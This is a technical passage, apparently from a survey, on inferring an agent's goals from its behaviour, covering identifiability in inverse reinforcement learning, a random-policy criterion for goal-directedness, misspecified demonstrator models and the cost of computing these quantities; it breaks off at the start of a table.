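*Redistribution* changes the rewards for different next states but keeps their probability-weighted average the same. Suppose there is no traffic report and the motorway jams one morning in five. A reward of 1 for a clear run and −4 for a jam averages 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, the same as a reward of 0 for both. The commuter chooses the road but not the traffic, so she behaves the same under either reward. Rewards for transitions that never happen can take any value because they don't affect the average. If the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution cannot change it.

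### What behaviour reveals in one environment

An optimal demonstrator reveals the least about the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that even if the demonstrator takes every optimal action some of the time, an observer learns only which actions are optimal in each state. For example, someone who sees a commuter always take the motorway can't tell whether it saves a minute or an hour. In general, an observer can assign any values to the states, then choose rewards under which the optimal actions attain those values and the others fall short by any amount.

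An observer can learn more about the reward from a demonstrator who makes mistakes than from one who always acts optimally. If a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 0.1 per minute takes the motorway on 90 percent of mornings, the motorway must be worth ln 9 / 0.1, or about 22 minutes, more to her than the back road. When the observer knows β, a Boltzmann policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. Skalse and colleagues prove the same for a maximum-causal-entropy policy, although the two kinds of demonstrator plan differently.

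These results assume that the observer knows the whole policy. Both noisy demonstrators take every action sometimes, so with enough recorded trajectories the observer misses only the rewards in states that no demonstrator can reach. An optimal demonstrator may also avoid states it could reach, and the rewards there can be almost anything, as long as they don't make a visit worthwhile.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for the whole set of candidates under maximum causal entropy. For any function v of the state, the reward

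r(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

produces the observed policy π, and v is then the demonstrator's value function. The trivial estimator that Rawat and Rust describe, the logarithm of the policy, is the case in which v is 0 and β is 1. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 rewards to find. The policy supplies 3 independent numbers per state, since each state's probabilities add up to 1, so 10 numbers remain free, one for each state. The policy mixes the immediate reward of an action with the value of where it leads, and a single environment gives no way to separate them.

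For some purposes, it isn't necessary to distinguish between these rewards. For example, Skalse and colleagues find that trajectories from any of the three demonstrators are enough to compute an optimal policy for the same environment.

### When more environments help

Changing the discount rate changes how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones, so it can distinguish rewards that produce the same behaviour at a single rate. With γ = 0.9, a commuter who gains 9 by entering the café and loses 10 by leaving it one step later is indifferent to the detour, as is a commuter who doesn't care about cafés. With γ = 0.5, the first commuter counts the loss as 5, gains 4 overall and usually goes to the café, while the second is still indifferent.

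A different street plan can also reveal whether the 9 points exist. Suppose she gets them for turning left at home, which leads to the café. If roadworks divert the left-hand street straight to the office, she would get the 9 points for turning left and lose none later, so her choice would depend on whether they exist.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments with the same reward are generally enough to identify it up to an added constant, if the demonstrator follows the maximum-causal-entropy model with a known β and the environments differ enough in their discount rates or transition probabilities. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates this condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second gives the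 same new reward in both. Potentials that are the same in every state don't count, because they only add a constant to the reward.

Two environments may satisfy the condition and still be too similar in practice. If the second discount rate is 0.89 instead of 0.5, the detour is worth 9 − 8.9 = 0.1, and a small error in the estimated policy would hide it. Cao and colleagues also contrast their result with Amin and colleagues' work on optimal demonstrators, in which the observer needs several well-chosen environments and learns a reward that depends only on the state, up to scale as well as a constant.

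A deadline can replace a second environment, because the policy changes as the deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues show that a single environment can be enough to identify the reward if the reward doesn't change over time and the observer knows the reward at the end. In a deterministic environment where the agent can stay put at the start and reach every state within d steps, a deadline d + 1 steps away suffices. A deadline doesn't suffice if the agent must alternate between two groups of states, because adding c to every reward in one group and subtracting c/γ from every reward in the other would leave behaviour unchanged.

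The observer can also restrict the form of the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* gives a condition under which one environment identifies a state-only reward up to a constant. The condition is that shaping the reward with any potential that varies between states would make it depend on the action too. This fails, for example, if all actions lead to the same states with the same probabilities.

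Cao and colleagues' results apply to rewards r(s, a). If rewards can also depend on the next state, shaping cannot be detected from behaviour in any number of environments with the same discount rate. It is harmless in those environments because it never changes what the agent should do.

Redistribution is more dangerous. Suppose a clear run on the motorway earns x and a jam earns −4x. If the motorway jams one morning in five, the average is zero whatever x is. If it starts to jam every other morning, the average becomes −1.5x, which can be any number because x can. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that wherever the transition probabilities change, the learned reward can imply any average reward. They conclude that most sources of data about rewards are too ambiguous to guarantee that the learned reward transfers to a new environment. Observing the commuter under both rates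 of jams would help, since the averages at two different rates determine both rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that transfer can be guaranteed without fully identifying the reward, if the transition matrices of the environments are linearly independent.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly accept the ambiguity and either choose one candidate reward or aim to recover less than the exact reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that a softmax policy depends only on differences between the values of actions in the same state, so adding the same amount to all of them does not change the policy. The paper adds a normalisation, a constraint that only one candidate meets. A common normalisation sets the reward of a particular action to zero in every state, but if that action's true reward is not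 zero, forecasts for a new environment can be wrong.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) picks one candidate reward by a least-squares criterion and proves how fast the estimate converges to it as data accumulate, but that candidate may not be the demonstrator's reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the identifiability result from finite environments to very general state and action spaces. In a fixed environment, the reward is still determined only up to shaping and changes in places that the demonstrator visits with probability zero.

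*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) studies a player who responds to another player's strategy. Observing one fixed pair of strategies may not be enough to determine the responder's reward, so the goal is to infer a reward that produces approximately the same best responses as the true one.

### The blind spots of the random-policy criterion

T_U depends on U only through the set of policies that do at least as well as π*, so changing U does not change the score if the probability of this set under ξ stays the same.

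Multiplying U by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the order of the policies. Redistribution under ζ doesn't change their values. Shaping lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, the average potential of the starting state. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if they differ only by positive scaling, shaping and redistribution. The criterion therefore can't distinguish such rewards, whatever policy it scores.

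Shaping is less of a problem for the criterion than for IRL, because the criterion scores utility functions over whole histories. The discounted sum of a shaped reward is U(h) − Φ(s₀). If the agent always starts in the same state, the original and shaped rewards give utility functions that differ only by a constant.

But the criterion also fails to detect some differences that change the ranking. Suppose the shopkeeper accepts all ten orders. Any goal that gives a positive number of points for accepting each order then has a T_U of 1/1024, however the points are divided. Even goals with nothing in common can tie, since "accept the first order" and "accept the second order" both have a T_U of 1/2 if she accepts both. If she were a Boltzmann demonstrator, observing her repeatedly would separate these two goals, because she would answer at random whenever an order didn't matter to her.

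Replacing U by its square, or by another increasing function of U, sometimes changes the score. It makes no difference if the policies and the environment are deterministic, because the order of the histories then fixes the order of the policies. But it can change the score when outcomes are random. Suppose the back road always takes 30 minutes, while the motorway takes 20 when clear and 50 when jammed. The motorway jams one morning in four, and there is no traffic report. The motorway is faster on average, at 27.5 minutes, but its average squared time is 925, against 900 for the back road. A commuter who minimises average squared time therefore prefers the back road.

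| Difference between two rewards | Optimal demonstrator | Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy, β known | The same, β unknown | Random-policy criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping or redistribution | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Positive scale | Hidden | Visible | Hidden | Hidden |
| Relative size of the stakes | Hidden | Visible | Visible | Visible only if it changes T_U |
| Reversed sign | Visible | Visible | Visible if β must be positive | Visible |

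In the third column of results, an observer who doesn't know β can't tell a reward of 1 with β = ln 9 from a reward of 10 with β = (ln 9)/10, because only the product of reward and β affects behaviour. The observer can still infer the ratios between rewards. If the shopkeeper accepts one kind of order 90 percent of the time and another kind 99 percent, the second is worth about 2.1 times as much to her, whatever β is.

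When β is unknown, the behaviour of noisy demonstrators determines the reward up to scale, shaping and redistribution. By Skalse and Abate's theorem, this is equivalent to knowing how the reward ranks all policies in that environment. In principle, IRL can therefore learn more about a goal than the criterion, which reduces the ranking to a single number for each goal. But IRL gets this extra information from how often demonstrators make each mistake, so the information is only as reliable as the model of those mistakes.

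### What the simplicity prior can settle

When two goals have the same T_U, only their complexity separates them. If they differ only in the scale of their rewards, the prior favours the one with rounder numbers, which is harmless. The prior is more useful when goals differ in situations that haven't come up. "Accept every order" is simpler than "accept these ten orders and refuse all later ones", so the prior favours the goal that generalises. Ramachandran and Amir's general-purpose priors do not favour it in this way.

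The prior also helps against some redistributed rewards because they are complex. For example, a reward that balances clear runs against jams on hundreds of roads has to include the probability of a jam on each road.

A preference for simpler goals can't settle cases in which both explanations are simple. If the motorway jams one morning in five, a commuter who loses 2 units of reward in every jam behaves the same as one who loses 0.4 whenever she uses the motorway. Either goal's description may be a few bits shorter, depending on the programming language. If the city gets rid of the jams, only the second commuter still loses 0.4 by using the motorway.

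### A goal and its opposite

The criterion gives almost no credit to the reverse of a goal that the agent pursues well. The shopkeeper who accepts nine orders out of ten scores 6.54 bits for "one point per yes". For "one point per no" she has one point, and 1,023 of the 1,024 policies do at least as well, so she scores 0.0014 bits. In general,

T_U + T_−U = 1 + (the probability that a random policy ties with π*)

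At least one of the two tail probabilities is therefore 1/2 or more, so U and −U can't both score above one bit.

MEG, MacDermott and colleagues' measure, gives U and −U the same score because it lets β be negative. The best β is ln 9 for "one point per yes" and −ln 9 for "one point per no". Both predict the shopkeeper's answers equally well and score 3.68 nats, or 5.31 bits. This is reasonable for a measure of how strongly behaviour depends on a goal, since someone who reliably does the opposite of U is not acting at random. But an observer who uses MEG to infer a goal must also check the sign of β. In Bayesian IRL β is positive, and with β = ln 9 her answers are 9⁸, or about 43 million, times as likely under "one point per yes" as under its reverse.

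### Is an ideal agent's goal unique?

Kosoy conjectured in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that an ideal agent's behaviour nearly determines its goal. Such an agent follows a policy that is optimal for some computable utility function under a known Solomonoff prior, and that no computable policy can match. More precisely, she conjectured that two utility functions U₁ and U₂ are *locally equivalent* if the same ideal policy is optimal for both. This means that for every infinite history, there are numbers a > 0 and b such that U₁ = a·U₂ + b on all histories that share a long enough beginning with it. She didn't expect the policy to determine the utility function completely, since a few small changes in reward may not affect the best policy.

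A commenter asked whether one could change U slightly, far from what the agent does. In a game of Go, for example, making one strange position worth −1.01 instead of −1 shouldn't alter the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated and gave a counterexample. Let U₂ equal U₁ except after some action the policy never takes, where U₂ is 0. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so this makes the avoided branch as bad as possible, and the policy stays optimal.

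She suggested four possible repairs: let utility depend only on observations, not actions; use a class of reward functions she calls instrumental; compare the two functions only on histories the policy can produce; or require the policy to be optimal even after actions it would never take.

The commenter then found a problem with the first repair. Let k be the number of times in a row that the agent sees a certain light at the start of its history, and compare U₁ = 1 − 2^−k with U₂ = 1 − 3^−k. Both reward a longer unbroken run, so if pressing one button is the best way to keep the light on, "always press it" is optimal for both. After n sightings, local equivalence would require a = (3/2)^n, so no single a works for every n. This policy is very simple, so it isn't the ideal agent of the conjecture. The commenter suspected that the problem would remain for ideal agents but had no example.

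Kosoy had already answered a broader version of the objection. In the discussion of her first measure, a commenter pointed out that two different goals can have the same optimal policy, so behaviour can't reveal which one the agent has. She replied that the aim is to act well for the unknown goal, not necessarily to identify it. If the observed policy is already optimal, copying it is enough. She hoped for a stronger result, in which the observed policy is the best that limited computation allows and the observer uses more computation to find a better one.

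This makes the task easier, but it doesn't remove the difficulty in the counterexample. An assistant with more computing power or more options would have to evaluate actions that the original agent avoids, and U₁ and U₂ differ on exactly those actions. Kosoy acknowledges that her third repair, which ignores such actions, might not be enough for superimitation. She also notes a tension in the whole approach. One can presumably infer the goal exactly only when the agent is ideal, and then there is nothing to improve. For a less capable agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of pursuing it more effectively.

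### When the agent's rationality is unknown

The ambiguity is much greater if the observer doesn't know how the agent turns its goal into behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong call this link a *planner*, a function p that takes a reward R and returns a policy. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π* if p(R) = π*. Whatever the observed policy, every reward has a compatible planner, because a planner can return π* for every reward. Behaviour alone therefore excludes no reward. Citing earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever an assistant then does, there is some reward it can't exclude under which its loss is at least half the largest possible.

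More environments don't necessarily help, since the planner could be irrational in a different way in each. Mindermann and Armstrong ask whether a simplicity prior over pairs would help, and describe three degenerate pairs. Applied to the commuter, they are:

- She wants nothing, and her planner returns her actual policy for any reward.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, which is the contrived goal, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
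- She wants to avoid exactly what she does, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any compatible pair gives a way to compute the policy, so no pair can be simpler than the policy by more than a constant. All three degenerate pairs take little more to describe than the policy itself, so they are close to this minimum.

A reasonable planner-reward pair also has a counterpart of similar complexity, in which the reward is reversed and the planner reverses it back. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who is fairly good at getting what she wants from one who wants the opposite and is equally bad at getting it. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions* about the planner or the reward, which no observation can supply.

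The methods compared here avoid the theorem by fixing most of the planner in advance:

| Method | How the agent turns a goal into behaviour | What the observer may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's IRL | It follows an optimal policy | Nothing |
| Bayesian IRL | It chooses actions in proportion to exp(β Q*) | β |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | It chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q_soft) | The size of the weights |
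| MEG | It follows a soft policy | β, including its sign |
| Random-policy criterion | It picks at random among the baseline policies that are good enough | How good is good enough |

Kosoy argues, against Mindermann and Armstrong, that one can ascribe a utility function from behaviour alone. She doesn't look for the simplest pair, and all three degenerate pairs score badly on her measure. The constant goal in the first pair and the contrived goal in the second score no more than about zero. In the third pair, the goal is to avoid exactly what the commuter does. Every policy meets that goal at least as well as the commuter's, and the score is far below zero.

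This removes the degenerate pairs and the mirror images, but it assumes that agents achieve what they want better than random policies would. That is a normative assumption in Mindermann and Armstrong's sense, though a mild one.

The criterion doesn't always separate a bias from a preference. The earlier commuter's mistakes all come from one 10-bit habit, and with a simplicity prior as the baseline, "save time" scores at most 60 bits for her. "Save time but keep the habit" takes 50 bits to describe. Her policy is optimal for that goal and takes 110 bits, so the goal also scores about 110 − 50 = 60 bits. The habit lengthens the descriptions of the policy and the goal by the same amount, so the criterion gives almost no basis for calling the habit a mistake.

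Daniel Kokotajlo, another alignment researcher, objected that Mindermann and Armstrong's reasoning could also be used against physics, which explains events by laws and initial conditions. Physics has degenerate explanations too, such as an empty starting state with a law that lists everything that ever happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless there. He also found a gap in the argument. The degenerate pairs are built from the policy, so if the shortest way to generate a person's policy uses their real goal and planner, the degenerate pairs are slightly longer than the true one. Even if the true pair is complicated or nobody has found it, a simpler one need not exist. Kokotajlo still suspected that simplicity isn't sufficient.

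Stuart Armstrong answered that the two cases differ, because physicists with unlimited data and computing power could finish predicting events, whereas someone who could predict a person perfectly would still have to decide which of the person's actions were mistakes. The true pair also contains more information than the policy, because one can compute from it how far each action falls short of what the person wants. Under the degenerate pairs, either none of the person's actions are mistakes or all of them are. Unless there is a short way to work out people's biases from their behaviour, the true pair must be considerably more complex than these. Nobody has found such a way, which Armstrong took as evidence that none exists. Adding two bits of information would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but he expected others almost as bad to take their place.

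Kokotajlo was not persuaded, and he correctly objected that the theorem doesn't establish that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. This gap doesn't affect the mirror image or the commuter's habit.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

Fixing the planner in advance creates a different risk, because the real planner will never match it exactly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives examples. Most IRL methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but in experiments people's discount rates fall as the delay gets longer. Most also assume that people are neutral towards risk, though people often aren't. The paper cites a study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced them. Freedman and colleagues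 found that an observer who is wrong about which options a person considered can sometimes go catastrophically wrong. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data before inferring the reward, and met serious practical difficulties.

Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper gives an exact test for when a wrong model does no harm. Suppose the observer needs only some feature of the reward, such as which policies are optimal, and would get it right if the model were correct. A wrong model still gets it right if and only if the demonstrator behaves as the model predicts for some reward with the same feature as the true one. (The test also requires that the behaviour be possible under the model.)

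An observer who assumes the wrong β in a Boltzmann model can still infer a reward that ranks policies correctly. If β is really 1 and the observer assumes 2, the demonstrator acts like the assumed agent with half the reward, which ranks all policies the same way. If the observer needs the whole ranking, this is the only error in the model that is safe to make, because scaling the reward is the only change that preserves the ranking and also affects a Boltzmann policy.

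An observer who needs only the optimal policies can tolerate more errors by the demonstrator, as long as the actions the demonstrator takes most often in each state are exactly the optimal ones. If a shopkeeper gives the wrong answer to one order in ten, whether the order is worth 1 point or 100, a Boltzmann observer will wrongly conclude that all orders are worth the same. The observer will still correctly infer that she should accept every order. Random slips are therefore fairly harmless for this purpose, but systematic errors can lead the observer to infer the wrong policy. If a commuter misses the same turn on most mornings, the observer will infer that she prefers the longer way.

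A wrong discount rate can reverse the inferred preference. The impatient commuter gains 9 by entering the café and loses 10 by leaving it, so at her discount rate of γ = 0.5 the detour is worth 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4 to her. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 needs a reward that makes the detour worth 4 at that rate, such as −14 for entering and 20 for leaving, since −14 + 0.9 × 20 = 4. At her real discount rate, this reward makes the detour worth −14 + 0.5 × 20 = −4, so an assistant that used it would keep her away from the café.

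The random-policy criterion has no β to misspecify, but a wrong discount rate causes the same problem. At γ = 0.9 her true reward makes both routes equally good, so that reward scores zero. The false reward scores one bit if the two routes are equally likely under the baseline. ADAM does not assume a particular discount rate, because it searches over utility functions of whole histories, which include every computable way of discounting.

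## Computing and approximating the answers

No computer can carry out ADAM's search over all computable utility functions. Bayesian and maximum-entropy IRL search a much smaller space, and researchers have run both on real problems. Most of the computation goes into planning, because a program has to work out how an agent with a given reward would act before it can judge how well that reward explains the behaviour.

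### Sampling rewards

There is no formula for the mean of the posterior in Bayesian IRL, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it from samples. They use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that in the long run visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. From the current reward r, the program proposes a slightly different reward r′ and moves there with probability

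min{1, P(r′ | data) / P(r | data)}

Otherwise it stays at r. Only the ratio matters, so the program doesn't have to compute the constant that makes the posterior add up to 1. But the likelihood depends on Q*, so the simplest version has to solve an MDP at every step.

Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, avoids most of this work by storing the optimal policy for the current reward. As long as that policy stays optimal, the Q-values are a linear function of the reward and easy to update. After each proposal, PolicyWalk checks whether any action now beats the one the policy takes. If so, it runs policy iteration, a standard planning method, starting from the old policy, which usually takes only a few rounds. Suppose the only unknown is how many minutes the commuter would give up to take the back road. Following the traffic report is optimal for any number from 0 to 10, so PolicyWalk replans only when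 the walk crosses 10.

The walk also has to run until its position no longer depends on where it started. For N states and a uniform prior, Ramachandran and Amir prove that about N² log(1/ε) steps bring the samples within ε of the posterior, provided that the largest possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. This condition limits the guarantee to cases in which the behaviour is weak evidence, though they consider it harmless because the rewards can be scaled up afterwards. If β stays the same, rewards that small describe a demonstrator who acts almost at random, and the data can change the relative probability of two rewards by at most a constant factor. Raising β to compensate makes the bound in their proof grow exponentially.

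### Starting from the values

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reverses the calculation. Its algorithm, ValueWalk, proposes a set of Q-values and derives the reward from them:

r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)

If an action has a Q-value of 10 and always leads to a state whose best action has a Q-value of 8, then with γ = 0.9 its reward is 10 − 7.2 = 2.8. This calculation requires no planning, whereas finding Q-values from rewards requires solving for all of them together. The program then evaluates the prior on the rewards and the likelihood on the Q-values. It also corrects for sampling Q-values instead of rewards, though omitting this correction made no significant difference.

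This calculation is easy to differentiate, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the gradient of the posterior to propose rewards that are far from the current sample but still probable. The paper compares ValueWalk with PolicyWalk and with a gradient-based version of PolicyWalk. Successive samples in a random walk resemble each other, so the table gives the seconds needed to produce the equivalent of one independent sample.

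| Size of grid | ValueWalk | PolicyWalk with gradients | PolicyWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 states | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 36 states | 0.71 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| 144 states | 0.77 | 18.4 | 246 |

At 144 states, PolicyWalk would take nearly three days to draw a thousand independent samples, while ValueWalk would take 13 minutes. Gradients account for a factor of about 13 of the speedup, and the switch to Q-values accounts for a further factor of 24.

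ValueWalk is still slow on larger problems. On three simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, it took between 2 and 19 hours on one graphics card. AVRIL, the earlier fast method, took one to five minutes, but it learns only a single estimate of the Q-values. ValueWalk also needed fewer demonstrations than AVRIL to reach expert performance.

The 2026 method of Bajgar and colleagues, which learned two Atari games from pixels, also starts from Q-values but replaces the random walk with variational inference. It assumes that the posterior over Q-values is Gaussian and adjusts the means, variances and correlations by gradient descent, for about 20,000 iterations per run. This requires some approximation. For example, the highest of several uncertain Q-values doesn't have a Gaussian distribution, so the program substitutes a Gaussian with approximately the same mean and variance.

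The approximation is worse for unlikely rewards than for typical ones. Bajgar and colleagues used each method to design cautious policies for their random gridworlds, then averaged each policy's return over the worst 10 percent of rewards in ValueWalk's posterior. ValueWalk's policies scored 62, and the new method's policies scored 50. In continuous environments, the user also has to choose a weight that balances the prior against the data, so the result is no longer strictly the posterior under Bayes' rule.

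Sampling takes more computation when the demonstrations come from several people with different goals. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, infer both the rewards and how many there are. On a 100-state grid with 20 demonstrations, their program took 134 seconds to run 500 rounds of sampling and sorted the demonstrations perfectly into two groups.

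Katupilla and Lakshminath also tried dividing the work among processors. Eight processors ran 100 rounds 4.8 times as fast as one, but accuracy at sorting the demonstrations fell from 0.80 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each processor adjusted its own copy of the rewards, and the merging step treated copies that differed by more than a millionth as different rewards. They suggest letting one process update the rewards for all the others.

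### Gradient steps for maximum entropy

In the version of maximum-entropy IRL that Gleave and Toyer describe, each round solves the soft Bellman equations backwards from the last time step, runs the resulting policy forwards and takes one gradient step on the weights.

One backward sweep covers every combination of state, action and next state, so it takes about |S|²|A| operations for |S| states and |A| actions. With L time steps there are L sweeps in each direction, so a gradient step takes about |S|²|A|L operations. Most real problems need far fewer because each action leads to only a few states. The Pittsburgh road network used by Ziebart and colleagues had over 300,000 segments but only about 900,000 possible moves between them, so a sweep took about 900,000 operations. If each move could have led to any segment, a sweep would have taken about 270 billion. Ziebart and colleagues saved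 more time by considering only reasonably good routes.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the published algorithms for the 2008 model compute the gradient only approximately when outcomes are random. Their own algorithm is exact, and in their experiments it recovered rewards better. Its basic form takes about |S|²|A|L² operations, with one factor of L arising because the program must treat each demonstration length separately. They remove that factor by using a dummy state to pad shorter demonstrations to the length of the longest. For demonstrations of up to 100 steps, this reduces the number of operations per gradient step by a factor of roughly 100. However, an exact gradient doesn't correct the 2008 model's assumption that an agent's preferences can influence random outcomes.

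Gradient steps can be relied on to find the best weights if the problem is *convex*, which here means that it has no local optimum worse than the best one. The 2008 problem is convex if the reward is a weighted sum of features and outcomes are certain. For causal entropy, Gleave and Toyer note that choosing a policy directly is not a convex problem in general, so they solve an equivalent problem over the weights, called the dual. The dual's objective is linear in the weights for any fixed policy. The program takes the maximum over all policies, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. This argument fails if a neural network replaces the weighted sum, and training can then stop at a local optimum.

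Each gradient step in maximum-entropy IRL still requires planning, but the method needs far fewer steps than a random walk. Katupilla and Lakshminath used 200 gradient steps when they ran it for comparison on their 100-state grid. In the ValueWalk experiments, PolicyWalk drew a million samples on a nine-state grid.

### Why the criterion is uncomputable

With Solomonoff priors, no program can calculate any of the criterion's main quantities exactly, because some programs run forever. Suppose the shortest known program for a utility function U has 43 bits, and a 40-bit program has run for a year without finishing. It may output U tomorrow or never, and no general method can determine which.

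Running more programs for longer lowers the estimate of K(U) towards its true value. It also raises the estimated probability of each policy under the baseline ξ, because every program that finishes adds weight to the policy it outputs. An observer who stops early therefore overestimates K(U), underestimates T_U and so overestimates g, even if the observer knows the environment belief ζ and can compare policies exactly. The errors in K(U) and g push the score g − K(U) in opposite directions, so the early result is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

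Limiting the programs' running time makes the prior computable, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that agents based on such priors typically remain intractable. For some narrower priors, such as those over MDPs with few states, efficient algorithms come close to optimal behaviour in the long run. But these priors assume that no mistake is irreversible, usually don't favour simple hypotheses, and can't represent the real world in enough detail. If mistakes can be irreversible, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm exists unless P = NP.

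### Pricing computation

The measure C from Kosoy's first version of the criterion, which charges for computation as well as length, represents a policy as a machine with a finite memory. At each step the machine reads an observation, updates its memory and picks an action. A circuit R describes this step, and a program P writes out the circuit. The complexity is

C = (length of P) + c₁·log₂(running time of P) + c₂·(memory used by P) + c₃·log₂(size of R) + c₄·(memory used by R)

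The memory used by R is the depth of the circuit or the number of bits the machine stores, whichever is larger. Each coefficient sets how many bits a unit of its resource counts for. Kosoy likens the resources needed to run P to those needed to train a system, and the resources needed to run R to those needed to use the system once trained.

Suppose the goal and the belief together take 100 bits. A 100-bit program can find the best policy by trying 2^300 candidates, while a program that lists the policy takes 300 bits. If the agent's score penalizes only length and the running time of P, it depends on c₁ as follows.

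| Price c₁ | Cost of the search program | Cost of the list | Bits left after subtracting 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 300 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 130 | 300 | 30 |
| 1 | 400 | 300 | 200 |

When computation carries no penalty, the agent gets no credit, as before. At a penalty of 1, listing the policy incurs a smaller total penalty than searching for it, and the agent scores 200 bits. According to Kosoy, raising the penalty can't lower the score by more than a constant, so an agent that looks intelligent when the penalty is low also does when it is high.

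Penalizing running time also makes C computable, because any program whose length and time penalty total less than n bits must finish within a known time. With c₁ = 1, a program of length ℓ can run for at most 2^(n−ℓ) steps. There are at most 2^ℓ such programs, so trying all programs of one length takes up to 2^n steps, and trying every length takes about n × 2^n. At a billion steps per second, that is 12 hours for n = 40 but 2,200 years for n = 60. Kosoy has listed how much computation it takes to evaluate the measure as an open problem.

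### Counting the policies that do as well

If there are finitely many policies and all are equally likely, calculating T_U is just counting, but even that can be hard. Suppose there are n equally common situations with two actions each. In situation i, one action earns w_i points, a positive whole number, and the other earns nothing. If the agent misses out on B points in total, another policy does at least as well exactly when it misses out on B or fewer. Therefore

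T_U = (number of sets of situations whose points add up to at most B) / 2^n

Counting these sets is the same as counting the ways to pack a knapsack that holds a weight of B, where item i weighs w_i. For example, suppose one order is worth 100 points and the other nine are worth 1 each. The shopkeeper who refuses one ordinary order misses 1 point, so B is 1. The sets that fit are the empty set and the nine sets containing a single 1-point order, so T_U is 10/1024, as before.

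Counting knapsack solutions is #P-complete. A fast algorithm for it would give a fast way to count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Calculating T_U exactly is at least as hard, because any knapsack problem with n items and capacity B can be turned into a T_U calculation by adding a situation worth exactly B points and letting the agent miss out on only that one. The sets that fit are then all the solutions of the original problem, plus the set containing only the new item, so multiplying T_U by 2^(n+1) and subtracting 1 gives the number of solutions to the original problem.

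The hard cases involve very large numbers. If the points are small, a program can go through the situations one at a time and keep a count of how many sets have each total up to B. For n situations this takes about n × B additions, or ten million when n is 1,000 and B is 10,000.

Approximate counting is fast even with large numbers. Martin Dyer's 2003 algorithm measures each weight in units of B/n² and rounds it down to a whole number, so the knapsack holds n² units and counting takes about n³ additions. Because of the rounding, some of the counted sets are slightly too heavy. Removing the heaviest item from any of these makes it fit, and Dyer uses this to show that at least one in n + 1 of the counted sets fits. Drawing counted sets at random and checking their true weights estimates the fraction that fit, which is then used to correct the count. For 1,000 situations, 100,000 draws keep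 the error to about 10 percent, however small T_U is. Štefankovič, Vempala and Vigoda later found an algorithm that needs no random draws.

These algorithms require the value to be a sum over separate decisions. In an MDP, the value of one decision usually depends on others. A simplicity prior also gives policies unequal weights that don't follow from their individual decisions. With either complication, an observer will probably have to estimate T_U by sampling.

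### Estimating a tiny probability

The simplest way to estimate T_U is to draw policies from ξ and count how many do at least as well as π*. With N draws, the relative error is about 1/√(N·T_U), so getting it down to 10 percent takes about 100 × 2^g draws. For g = 20, that is about 105 million. If evaluating a policy takes a millisecond, the calculation takes 29 hours, and each extra bit of g doubles the time.

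Less precision may be enough. An error of 10 percent in T_U changes g by about 0.14 bits. If none of a million random policies does as well as the agent, an observer can be 95 percent confident that T_U is below 3 in a million, and therefore that g is at least 18 bits. For a goal that takes 8 bits to describe, the net score is then at least 10.

When outcomes are random, lucky results can make the estimate of g far too low. Suppose one policy in a million is as good as the agent's, but one in a thousand looks as good in a single trial by luck. An observer who tests each policy once will estimate a g of about 10 instead of 20. The observer therefore needs to test promising policies repeatedly.

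*Multilevel splitting* breaks the rare event into a series of common ones. One version works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 policies from ξ and find their median value.
2. Discard the worse half and duplicate the rest.
3. Change each policy at random, for example by switching its action in one situation, in a way that leaves the baseline distribution unchanged. Reject any change that takes the value below the median. Repeat this until the copies are no longer alike.
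4. Find the new median and continue until it reaches the agent's value.

Each stage halves the remaining share of policies, so the calculation takes about g stages. The share that survives a stage has a relative error of about 1/√1000, or 3.2 percent. The squared errors of independent stages add, so for g = 20 the total error is √(20/1000), or about 14 percent. If every policy needs ten changes per stage, the calculation evaluates about 200,000 policies instead of 105 million. The last row below shows the commuter who picks the faster road in 900 of 1,000 situations.

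| g in bits | Plain sampling, 10% error | Splitting, ten changes per stage | Error of splitting in bits |
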